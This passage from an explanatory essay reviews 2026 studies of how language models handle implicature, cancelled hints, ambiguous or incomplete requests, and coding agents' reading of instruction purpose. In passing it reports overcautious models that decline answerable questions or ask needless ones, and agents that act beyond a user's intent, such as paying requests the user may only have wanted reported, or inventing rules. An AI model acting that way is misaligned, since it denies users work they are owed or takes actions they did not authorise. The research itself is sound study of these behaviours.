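GPT-4o wrote most of the material, and Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five people chose the same interpretation. On 400 hard items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67% and people averaged 88%. (The paper's introduction gives different figures, 76% for GPT-4o and 89% for people.) The gap overstates how far models lag in general, since Arai and Ren chose many of these items because models and people disagreed on them. Also, if the human average comes from the same answers used to select the items, it could hardly have fallen below 80%.

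A model's errors are more informative than its scores. One type of error is attributing ill intent to the speaker. An older sibling sees a younger one struggling with groceries and confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People read this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Another type is reading too much into a detail. A parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request for less noise, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

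In both cases, the model drew a stronger conclusion than the detail supported, but the test itself may encourage this. A reader who assumes that the test writer included "sheepish" for a reason is applying Grice's maxims to the test writer rather than to the parent. We can't tell from a multiple-choice item whether the same model would take offense at a real user's offer of help.

### Withdrawing an implicature

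A speaker can cancel an implicature, so a model that tracks what the speaker means should change its interpretation when this happens. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 271 items. In one, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," implying that Bo could buy them. Aya then withdraws the suggestion by adding, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

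A model recognizes the implicature if it gives "true" a higher probability than "false" for the implied statement. It recognizes the cancellation if the probability of "true" falls after the second remark. It must do both to pass the full test.

Models did about as well as people on "some" and "not all", but worse on hints in conversation. On short invented exchanges, the best full-test score for a model was 76%, compared with 90% for people. On items from real telephone conversations, the best was 40%, compared with 72% for people. Most of the difficulty was in recognizing the hint. On the telephone items, the best model recognized 60% of the hints, compared with 78% for people.

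The good scores on "some" are weak evidence that models respond to implied meaning. In a control, the experimenters removed the conversation and asked only whether the implied statement was true. Two large models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, still gave the expected answer for every "some" item. The prompt no longer contained the sentence that was supposed to carry the implicature, so their answers must have come from prior expectations about what is likely.

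Other controls varied the follow-up remark. Models did better when the speaker flatly denied the implied statement than when the speaker cancelled it subtly, but they still made mistakes, which suggests that some failures have more to do with negation than with hints. GPT-5.4 kept its earlier judgment in 96% of the telephone items when the follow-up was irrelevant, but it passed only 32% of the time when the follow-up weakened or strengthened the implied statement.

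Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them, but their test for keeping a belief is easier to pass. It only requires the model's probability to stay on the same side of 50%, whereas the test for changing a belief requires a measurable shift in the right direction. They estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers per item. If all ten were "true" before a strengthening remark, the estimate could not rise, and a small loss of confidence after a cancelling remark could easily go undetected.

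### Two speakers and a pile of blocks

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests cancellation through action. In its game, Build What I Mean, a model follows instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, to place colored blocks on a grid. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which eight are complete and 12 leave out either the color or the number of blocks.

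For instance, a speaker asks for a stack of three green blocks and adds, "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one." The usual inference is that the yellow stack should also be three blocks high. This is always right when the speaker is Pia, but for Lisa it is right in only four of the 12 incomplete instructions. The model sees the structure the speaker intended after every turn, so it can learn without being told that Lisa's words are reliable but that what she leaves out is not. Lisa's record cancels the implicature, even though her instructions look just like Pia's.

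In one version of the game, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. In the other, it could ask one question per turn before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. The experimenters added the penalty for questions because models had asked about almost every incomplete instruction without it. They tested three models from 2025.

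| Measure | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the usual inference, Pia / Lisa | 98% / 79% | 89% / 70% | 92% / 92% |
| Drop in confidence with Lisa, incomplete instructions | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Average questions asked, Pia / Lisa | 0.25 / 0 | 11.75 / 12 | 8.5 / 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were allowed | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

All three models made the usual inference with Pia, without any examples. When the instructions were complete, their confidence stayed close to the maximum with both speakers. When the instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less confident with Lisa and sometimes guessed a different color or height. These two models therefore distinguished what Lisa said from what her words would normally imply. Claude barely reacted to the difference between the speakers. When asked afterwards to compare the speakers,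 the models answered that Lisa left out more information than Pia, although both left out the same amount.

The models made poor use of this when they could ask questions. GPT-5.1 had lost the most confidence with Lisa but never asked her anything. Gemini asked both speakers about almost every incomplete instruction, and Claude asked Lisa only slightly more often than Pia. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half of the human participants typed at least one question, even though they got no reply. Those participants asked on 37.1% of turns with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia.

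The question game is small, with four sessions per model, and Claude asked 38 questions with one speaker and 34 with the other. The confidence ratings also come from separate sessions, and asking for a rating may lead a model to consider doubts it would otherwise ignore. The results show that a model's stated confidence poorly predicts whether it will ask, but they don't show that GPT-5.1 knew it was likely to be wrong on a particular turn and built anyway.

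### When is a question worth its cost?

The scoring rules let us calculate when a builder should ask. Let p be the probability that the builder gets the structure right without asking. Its expected score is then

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If the answer to a question guarantees a correct structure, asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. Building without asking earns an average of 20p − 10 points, where p is the probability that the structure is correct. The two options are equal when p = 0.75, so a builder should ask when its confidence is below 75% and build when it is above.

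With Pia, the usual inference is always right, so a builder who has learned this should never ask. With Lisa, it is right one time in three. Building without asking then loses 3.3 points on average, while asking gains 5. Here is how three strategies would score on the 24 incomplete instructions, assuming no mistakes in placing the blocks:

| Strategy | Pia | Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
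| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked questions, and Gemini almost always did. No builder could reach 180 without luck, because it has to find out which speaker is which, but Gemini had plenty of chances to learn this. Every answer from Pia matched what Gemini could have inferred without asking, yet it kept asking despite the penalty.

Getting an answer doesn't guarantee success. Gemini asked about nearly every gap and still got 14% of the structures wrong. If a builder succeeds with probability q after asking, it should ask only when its confidence is below q − 0.25. For a builder that still fails one time in ten after getting an answer, that threshold is 65%.

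The same reasoning applies outside the game. If the answer to a question would remove all doubt, the assistant should ask when its chance of error is greater than the points lost by asking divided by the difference in points between a right and a wrong result. Here that threshold is 5 / 20, or 25%. If a mistake would delete a user's files and lose 90 points instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 5 / 100, or 5%.

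### A test that a reader could run

These experiments suggest a way to test any hint. The main tool is the minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the feature under test. In the message about the report, changing "still" to "finally" is enough to remove the hint, because a user whose summary is finally three pages long is presumably satisfied with it. The user attaches the same summary in every version, and the other versions in this table rule out other explanations.

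| Version | What the user writes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The report is due at five and the summary is still three pages. | Shorter summary |
| Minimal pair | The report is due at five and the summary is finally three pages. | Length unchanged |
| Paraphrase | I have to hand in the report by 5 p.m., and I haven't got the summary below three pages. | Shorter summary |
| Cancelled | The hint, after an earlier message asking the model to keep a log of the report's progress | Log entry, length unchanged |
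| Length control | The hint, after an equally long message asking for British spelling | Shorter summary |
| Direct request | Please shorten the summary. | Shorter summary |

If a model cuts text whenever it sees a deadline and a page count, it will also cut text in the minimal pair and the cancelled version. If it reacts to the word "still", it will miss the paraphrase. Rewording can also test other features, such as the tag question in "The code is safe, isn't it?" The direct request checks whether the model can shorten the summary at all.

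It's better to cancel the hint through context, as in the table, than by adding "but leave the length alone". A model that reads everything literally would obey those words too, so its success would not show that it had understood the hint. The earlier message also makes the conversation longer, which may change the model's behavior whatever the message says. The length control therefore adds the same length but leaves the hint intact. Similarly, when Kou and colleagues added a sentence about the speaker's intention to a model's reasoning, they compared its effect with that of a neutral sentence of exactly the same length.

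A single baseline is risky, because "finally" may have effects of its own. The experimenter should write several, such as "the summary is now three pages, as planned", and check that the result holds for all of them. Using several baselines matters even more in experiments on politeness and rudeness, where changing the tone usually means changing many words at once.

The experimenter should then apply all three measures to the same items, in separate conversations so that a question about meaning doesn't point the model to the hint. A program can score the model's behavior here by counting the words in the summary, but scoring other responses requires reading them. Kou and colleagues had language models classify free-form answers, but even the best model agreed only moderately with human experts, so the researchers based their main results on fixed choices.

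A model choosing between fixed answers may favor one of them regardless of what the speaker implied. Kou and colleagues told models that a speaker had said, "Some teenagers criticize Guy," and asked whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the implicature, "yes", 19 percentage points more often when it reasoned at length before answering. But lengthy reasoning also made it say "yes" 8 points more often when the experimenters removed the speaker's sentence. When they reworded the question so that "no" expressed the implicature, lengthy reasoning made it choose the implicature 13 points less often. Much of the apparent gain was therefore a greater tendency to say "yes". Tests that ask a model about meaning should include a version without the message and a version with the answers reversed, and should shuffle the options.

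Each item also needs human judges, preferably at least five, because some hints that seem obvious to their author will not be obvious to anyone else. The best human participant scored only 92% on the exchanges that Ruis and colleagues used, so a perfect score may be the wrong target. One group should decide what each message means and another should provide the human score, which avoids the circularity in DRInQ. The experimenter should choose the items before seeing how any model does on them.

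One hint can't support a general conclusion, and writing dozens takes time. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) use Grice's maxims to generate variants of existing questions. They reverse a presupposition, swap a key word for a related one, replace a quantifier ("Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?") or add context. They designed these variants to test whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. Most of the changes alter the literal question, so they are more useful for creating new items and contrasts than for paraphrasing, and a person should check each one.

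The last step is to calculate the margin of error, which should be based on the number of different hints rather than the total number of runs. For example, an experimenter might write 20 hints and run each one 50 times. If the model responds to the implied meaning of 15 hints every time and misses it in the other five every time, it succeeds in 750 of 1,000 runs. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives a success rate of 75% with a margin of error of about 3 points. But repeating the same hints doesn't show how the model would handle new ones. Based on the number of hints, the margin is about 19 points.

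A simple solution is to draw 20 hints at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this several thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on the particular hints. Kou and colleagues use 10,000 such draws and also run each test with three random seeds, which shows how much the results vary between runs.

Small differences are hard to interpret without the number of test items and a margin of error. *Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a short conference abstract, concludes that newer models have become worse at pragmatic inference. In one experiment, switching from pragmatic to literal instructions changed GPT-3.5's rate of "false" answers by about 3 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 1.5, and did not change GPT-4.1's. The abstract gives neither figure. With 100 items, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 would be about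 three answers.

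## What do models do when a request leaves something out?

Every request leaves something out, but most omissions do no harm. A prompt is underspecified if, even with its context, it leaves open a choice that affects whether the response is right. "Who played Annie?" is underspecified because different actresses took the role in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. "What breed is this?" isn't underspecified if the user attaches a photograph of one dog, because the photograph makes clear what "this" means. A request for a pancake recipe that doesn't give the number of people is a borderline case, since a recipe for four is a sensible default and the wrong quantity is a small mistake.

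Whether context settles an omission also depends on what the reader knows. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected real questions from Korean websites, including "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" with a screenshot. Someone who knows the game Genshin Impact might recognize the quest, while anyone else would have to ask. Users also omit what seems too obvious to mention. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) give the example of a user who asks for code to remove duplicates from a list without saying that the remaining items should stay in order.

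A model can respond to an open question in four ways:

| Response | Example reply to "Who played Annie?" |
|---|---|
| Ask | Which version do you mean? |
| State an assumption and proceed | Assuming you mean the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn. |
| Cover several readings | Aileen Quinn in 1982, Alicia Morton in 1999 and Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014. |
| Choose one reading silently | Aileen Quinn. |

Answering several interpretations of a request works well when there are few of them and each answer is short. Choosing one without telling the user is fine when that interpretation is much more likely than the rest. Otherwise, it is the riskiest response, because the user may never learn that the model made a choice.

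### Noticing an ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models that can recognize an ambiguous question also ask the user to clarify it. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and the rest as clear. In one test, the prompt defined ambiguity and the model judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, the model answered the same questions, and a second model checked each reply for a clarifying question. They ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages about the question. The ten models they tested are now old, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest.

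The table shows four of them. Each cell gives the result without passages, then with them.

| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% / 74.8% | 51.8% / 47.5% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% / 62.4% | 61.9% / 35.8% | 0.5% / 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% / 64.0% | 30.4% / 29.6% | 2.3% / 0.3% |
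| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% / 56.0% | 68.2% / 39.3% | 1.9% / 1.0% |

Without passages, the ten models responded to between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous questions with a clarifying question. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, but its rate was slightly higher for clear questions (5.4%), so its clarifying questions had little to do with ambiguity.

The gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it is large, but saying the models "knew" which questions were ambiguous overstates how well they did in the first test. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Without passages, Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell the two kinds apart, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best, was only 24 percentage points more likely to call an ambiguous question ambiguous than a clear one. The setup also widened the gap, because the judging prompt listed ways a question can be ambiguous,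 while the answering test instructed the models to answer directly.

The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, and they made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie argue that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, since several models became less likely to call ambiguous questions ambiguous. But most of those models had an even larger drop in how often they called clear questions ambiguous. Measured by the difference between the two rates, nine of the ten models got better at telling the two kinds apart. So the passages generally improved recognition of ambiguity while reducing the number of clarifying questions, which supports the paper's main claim better than Su and Cardie's interpretation of these figures does.

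### When the gap is easy to see

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested omissions that are easier to notice than the one in "Who played Annie?", which looks like a complete question. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered both versions.

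| Outcome | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification, refusal or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Each model asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the shortened prompts (31.7% to 35.9%). That is far more than Su and Cardie found. The difference is more likely because "this chief" plainly refers to someone the user hasn't named than because the models are newer.

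Removing the referent roughly halved the share of prompts that got a correct answer. The share that got a wrong answer did not increase, because the models answered fewer questions. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Nearly half of the answers to the shortened questions were still correct, partly because some of those questions narrow the answer down considerably. The averages therefore mix severe omissions with fairly harmless ones.

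A user would have had trouble telling when a model was guessing. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers (5.7%) named the referent the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Wrong answers to shortened questions contained hedging words such as "might" about as often as wrong answers to full ones. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged models from asking questions or adding caveats.

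### Research reports that answer a different question

A wrong guess wastes more work when the answer is a long report. Deep research agents are language models that search the web repeatedly, read what they find and write a report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework called UnderSpec-DR to study what happens when users give these agents incomplete queries.

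They began with real use. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks. If an answer didn't meet their needs, they rewrote the query and tried again until they were satisfied. Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 such queries and found that 176 of the final versions contained information that the first lacked:

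- 45% added scope, such as a time period, place or population.
- 37% added terminology, meaning a precise technical term or name.
- 33% added preferences, such as criteria for a comparison or a format for the answer.

About a fifth of the 176 pairs fell into more than one category. The percentages describe the habits of only three people and exclude questions that the agent answered well the first time. Some additions may not have been omissions, because the researcher may have learned the right term or decided to narrow the topic only after reading the first report.

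Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the queries in three existing benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote each query without its scope, without its terminology, without its preferences, and without all three. The researchers checked the rewrites and corrected some. When they applied the method to the real queries, GPT-4o distinguished the rewrites from what people had first typed only slightly better than chance (58% and 54% in two runs).

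Three agents answered the complete and incomplete queries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each report met the need expressed in the complete query. These are the average scores, out of 1, for the complete query and for the version with everything removed:

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 → 0.294 | 0.477 → 0.308 | 0.457 → 0.258 |
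| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 → 0.215 | 0.524 → 0.377 | 0.391 → 0.214 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.840 → 0.334 | 0.438 → 0.207 | 0.431 → 0.259 |

The scores fell by 26% to 65%. Removing only the scope or only the terminology usually caused a significant drop too, while removing preferences had less effect.

Some drop in scores was inevitable, because the answers were judged against a need that the query no longer expressed. One query asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the mention of surgery was removed, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its answer was reasonable for the shorter query. The scores measure how much less useful the answers became to the user, and a lower score doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake.

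Other omissions did not lower the score. One query asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema, and the report scored full marks whether or not the query stated the severity, since it covered severe cases anyway. In another query, Wen and colleagues replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent". DR Tulu still discussed both substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The same type of omission can therefore leave the answer open in one query but lead the model to assume the right detail in another.

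Even for the least complete queries, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them hardly changed, at about 50% for DR Tulu and 70% for GPT-5.4. Wen and colleagues conclude that incomplete queries don't lead to more hallucination. However, the measure covers only claims with citations, and about half of DR Tulu's citations failed the test even when the query was complete. The result does show that checking citations won't reveal whether a report has answered the wrong question.

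In most conditions, the agents seldom mentioned that anything was missing. When Wen and colleagues removed only the scope, which their researchers had omitted most often, no agent asked a question in more than 1.7% of its runs on any benchmark. With everything removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs and the other two agents in at most 2%. In most conditions, the agents stated an assumption more often than they asked a question, especially on DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu stated one in about half of its runs.

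Wen and colleagues traced each word in the agents' searches to the user's query, an earlier search, a retrieved document or none of these, to see how the agents filled these gaps. When scope or terminology was missing, fewer of the words came from the user, and words with no visible source, which presumably came from the model's training, usually became more common. Part of this change occurs because a shorter query has fewer words to reuse. With everything removed, all three agents retrieved more new documents, but DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR took a smaller share of their new search terms from documents they had already found, so they didn't make up for the missing detail by learning from their reading. The agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less.

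### Questions about pictures

A picture can supply information missing from a request, but only if the model works out which part of the picture is relevant. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) sorts questions about photographs into four levels, each with its own suitable response. Some questions are clear. Others are vaguely worded, but one object stands out, so the model should infer what the user means. If there are two or three candidates, the model should cover them all, and if there are many, it should ask which one the user means.

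GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the questions in the last group. A prompt that explained the four options raised this to 5% for GPT-5 and 30% for Gemini. GPT-5 also scored below 1% where one object stood out, but that figure is misleading. Jang and Kim's sample answer for this level explains what "this" refers to, so GPT-5 probably lost credit for giving a plain answer, which is what most users would want.

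People didn't always choose the intended response either. For each of 200 questions, Jang and Kim asked three people to choose between answering, listing the possibilities and asking for clarification. The majority matched the intended choice on 98 of the 100 questions that called for an answer, but on only 32 of the 50 that called for a list and 32 of the 50 that called for clarification. When there are three or four possibilities, listing them and asking for clarification are both reasonable.

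Choi and colleagues measured how much vague wording lowers models' scores by pairing each of 653 real questions with a version that spelled out what the user had left implicit. The clearer wording raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search with the original wording helped GPT-5 slightly less, perhaps because a model has to interpret the question correctly before it can search for the answer.

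These gains overstate the effect of the omissions. Choi and colleagues had discarded questions that other models answered well in their original form, so they had selected for wording that was hard for models. The rewrites also supplied some of what a model would otherwise have had to work out from the picture. For example, the rewritten question about baby dragons named the game and the character who gives the quest.

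*Clarify or Answer* (2026) deals with cases in which the picture and the question are both clear, but the answer depends on circumstances the picture doesn't show. For example, a photograph of a parking sign doesn't show what day it is, so the model can't tell from it whether the user may park there now.

### How often do people ask?

People often don't ask about ambiguous requests, so it is not obviously a fault when models don't ask either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 conversations from the building game Minecraft, in which an architect described a structure and a builder put it together. Clarifying questions made up about 3% of utterances. The builders asked about missing details of the task, such as "what color blocks?", but almost never asked what an ambiguous word such as "that" referred to.

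More often, the builders placed some blocks and then checked with a question like "like that?" This is close to stating an assumption and proceeding, except that the builder shows the assumption by placing blocks instead of stating it. When one architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one", the builder guessed wrong, fixed the mistake and then checked.

Madge and colleagues gave language models the same conversations up to the point where a question might help. The models asked more than people did about ambiguous references and less about missing task details, and they never built something and then asked "like that?" However, the prompt told them that they must include a question if an instruction might be unclear, so the comparison shows what models ask about when told to ask, not how often they would ask by default. The human builders' approach of building first and then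 asking also suited the game. The architect was watching and a block is easy to remove, whereas the user of a deep research agent sees the mistake only when the report arrives.

### Does training reward an answer over a question?

Su and Cardie suggest that models don't point out ambiguity because training rewards complete answers. Suppose a request has four equally likely readings, and a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a clarifying question. Guessing earns a quarter of a point on average, while asking earns nothing, even if the user's reply would have led the model to the right answer.

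Human graders can create the same incentive without meaning to. The two graders in Sadi and colleagues' study originally scored the models' requests for clarification as if they were answers, and nearly always marked them wrong. The researchers later noticed this and reclassified 238 replies to the shortened prompts. If the people who rate answers for post-training make the same mistake, they will train models not to ask for clarification.

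Some direct evidence supports this explanation. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences went along with fewer follow-up questions. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes fixing this by showing raters the answer that each clarifying question leads to before they choose between asking and answering. If the results are equally good, the direct answer wins, so the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

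Changing a model's training rewards can lead it to ask questions or discourage it from asking them. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that was not penalized for declining answerable questions became much more cautious. It did best at declining and clarifying unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. Penalizing needless refusals restored much of that accuracy. These results don't show that rewards explain the behavior of any particular commercial model.

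Other explanations probably matter too. The models that Su and Cardie tested were poor at recognizing ambiguity, and a model can't ask about a gap it hasn't detected. Models may also have seen few examples of good clarifying questions. When Jang and Kim trained a small model on example responses alone, it went from asking a question in about 1% of the cases that called for one to 82%. Adding rewards raised this only to 86%. Training also didn't stop the models in the missing-referent study from asking when a gap was obvious.

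How a model handles missing information also depends on the setting. GPT-4.1 hardly ever asked clarifying questions in Su and Cardie's tests, but it did very well on *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that scores whole conversations and deducts points for unnecessary turns. Some models evidently ask too many questions when a task invites them. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, had a relatively high success rate on the same benchmark but lost so many points for extra turns that its overall score was strongly negative.

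The same problem appears in *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), which studied three open models that almost never asked about ambiguous pictures by default. Combining an instruction to ask with a direct adjustment of the models' internal states made them ask much more often, but they then also asked about clear pictures. Riedler and colleagues point out that needless questions break Grice's maxim of Quantity too.

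### The case for a stated assumption

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that an assistant deciding whether to ask should consider whether the user can correct a mistake afterwards, as well as how likely and how serious the mistake would be. An assistant that does this will act first when corrections are easy, as the Minecraft builders did. In a test on planning household tasks, the paper's method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked.

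Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

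The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 in the other group, and they accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They were most likely to miss a fault when it was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about. The recommendations they received also matched the preferences they had just expressed, so the effect may come from the tailored answer as much as from the questions.

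Stating an assumption avoids the delay of asking a question and tells the user what to check, but it doesn't improve the guess. In three of Wen and colleagues' four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports in which the agent didn't notice the gap, probably because agents tend to notice the more serious gaps. For serious gaps, a question before the search would often be worth the delay. For milder ones, the agent could state its assumption in the first line of the report, so that a user interested in tonsil surgery would see immediately that the report was about patients who cough up blood.

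## Do agents follow the wording of an instruction or its purpose?

A user who receives a report about the wrong patients can discard it and ask again. Mistakes are harder to undo when the model is an agent that can edit files, run commands on a server or move money. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" payment requests. The agent pays the overdue ones, although the user might have wanted to reject them or just to hear about them. If the agent states its assumption only after paying, the user learns of it too late to stop the payment.

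Many agents ask for permission before risky steps, but users may approve these requests without much thought. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests (cited in Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*).

An agent can follow the wording of an instruction but miss its purpose, or guess at the purpose and do more than the user wanted.

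### A payment that had already gone through

Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells a coding agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." The shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments succeeded and only the confirmation got lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, it will charge those customers twice. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this case to explain TiGanEval, a set of 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks.

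Every task has five requirements that a program can check. An agent could discover all of them by reading the project's files and records or by running experiments. Each task also has a full and a partial instruction. The full one states every requirement, while the partial one contains only what the owner understands about the problem, sometimes including a wrong idea about its cause. The partial instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, and never more than two.

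An agent succeeds only if it meets all five requirements. The eight strongest models succeeded on 61% to 83% of the tasks when given the full instruction. Their first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. The table shows four of these models. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average share of requirements met.

| Model | Partial instruction, told to follow it literally | Partial instruction, told to treat it as evidence | Full instruction |
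|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% / 31.9% | 10.9% / 48.8% | 64.1% / 88.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% / 34.7% | 21.9% / 68.8% | 75.0% / 92.2% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% / 47.5% | 28.1% / 69.4% | 81.3% / 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% / 50.3% | 25.0% / 66.3% | 81.3% / 94.4% |

The loss of 53 to 67 points is the difference between the last two columns. In both conditions, Liu and colleagues told the models that the owner's messages were evidence about the project and that the owner might be wrong about causes. The models therefore fell short even after a strong hint to look further.

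The first column is a control in which the models were told to treat the request as complete and leave other problems alone. Telling them to treat the request as evidence instead raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 points across the eight models. Adding such a line to an ordinary prompt would probably help less, because a model given neither instruction is likely to infer some requirements anyway.

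The success rate also overstates the loss, because meeting four requirements out of five counts as a failure. The share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 percentage points. The tasks are also unusual, because their designers made sure that the literal reading would fail. Liu and colleagues had people review 100 real coding sessions, which give a more typical picture. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The reviewers judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from what it had already seen. They could see the whole session, so the clues may have looked clearer to them than they were at the time.

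Agents in the evidence condition were allowed to look beyond the wording of their instructions, and they failed more often by misusing the evidence than by obeying literally. Liu and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of 100 failed attempts. In 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. In 25, it made up a rule instead of using the one the project documented. In 21, it ran a test that showed the problem but changed nothing.

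Complaints from a simulated owner helped only partly. After a failed attempt, the owner described one visible consequence, and the agent could try again, for up to four attempts in total. The eight models then reached success rates of 23% to 63%. Agents often fixed the reported problem but not the general one. In one task, the owner reported that a program had not released a network connection after it finished reading a response. The program also needed to release the connection when a response failed or when it stopped reading partway through.

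### What a user cannot imply

The shop owner did not imply that the agent should check whether a payment had gone through. A speaker can only imply what they mean, and the owner did not know that a timed-out payment could succeed.

Suppose instead that the owner had read the logs and written, "Add a retry module to pay again. Some of the timeouts did go through." The second sentence carries the implicature that the agent should avoid charging those customers again, since it would otherwise be pointless. The agent should build the same module in both cases. It can infer what the owner means from the longer message, whereas with the original it has to infer what the owner would want if they knew that some payments had gone through. This inference rests on the logs and the purpose of the request, which is to collect money that customers owe, rather than on the owner's wording.

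Only the owner who mentioned the successful payments gave a hint that can be cancelled, for example by adding, "but charge everyone again, I'll refund the duplicates by hand." The other owner doesn't know about those payments and so gave no such hint.

A case in between is less clear. The owner surely wants each customer to pay only once and would say so if asked. They may expect any competent programmer to take this for granted, and the request arguably implies it. But they can't have implied checking the logs before retrying, because they didn't know it was necessary.

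As the CSV example showed, a user's silence about an option is evidence against it only if the user knew about the option. An agent that assumed the shop owner knew every option might wrongly conclude that the owner had decided against checking for duplicates.

The distinction also affects whether asking will help. The simulated owner in TiGanEval answers only from what they know, and otherwise replies "I do not know" and tells the agent to find out from the project. An agent that asks "Are there any other requirements?" will learn nothing about duplicate payments. It has to read the logs first, and then it can ask whether to skip customers who have already paid.

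### When the agent picks the wrong target

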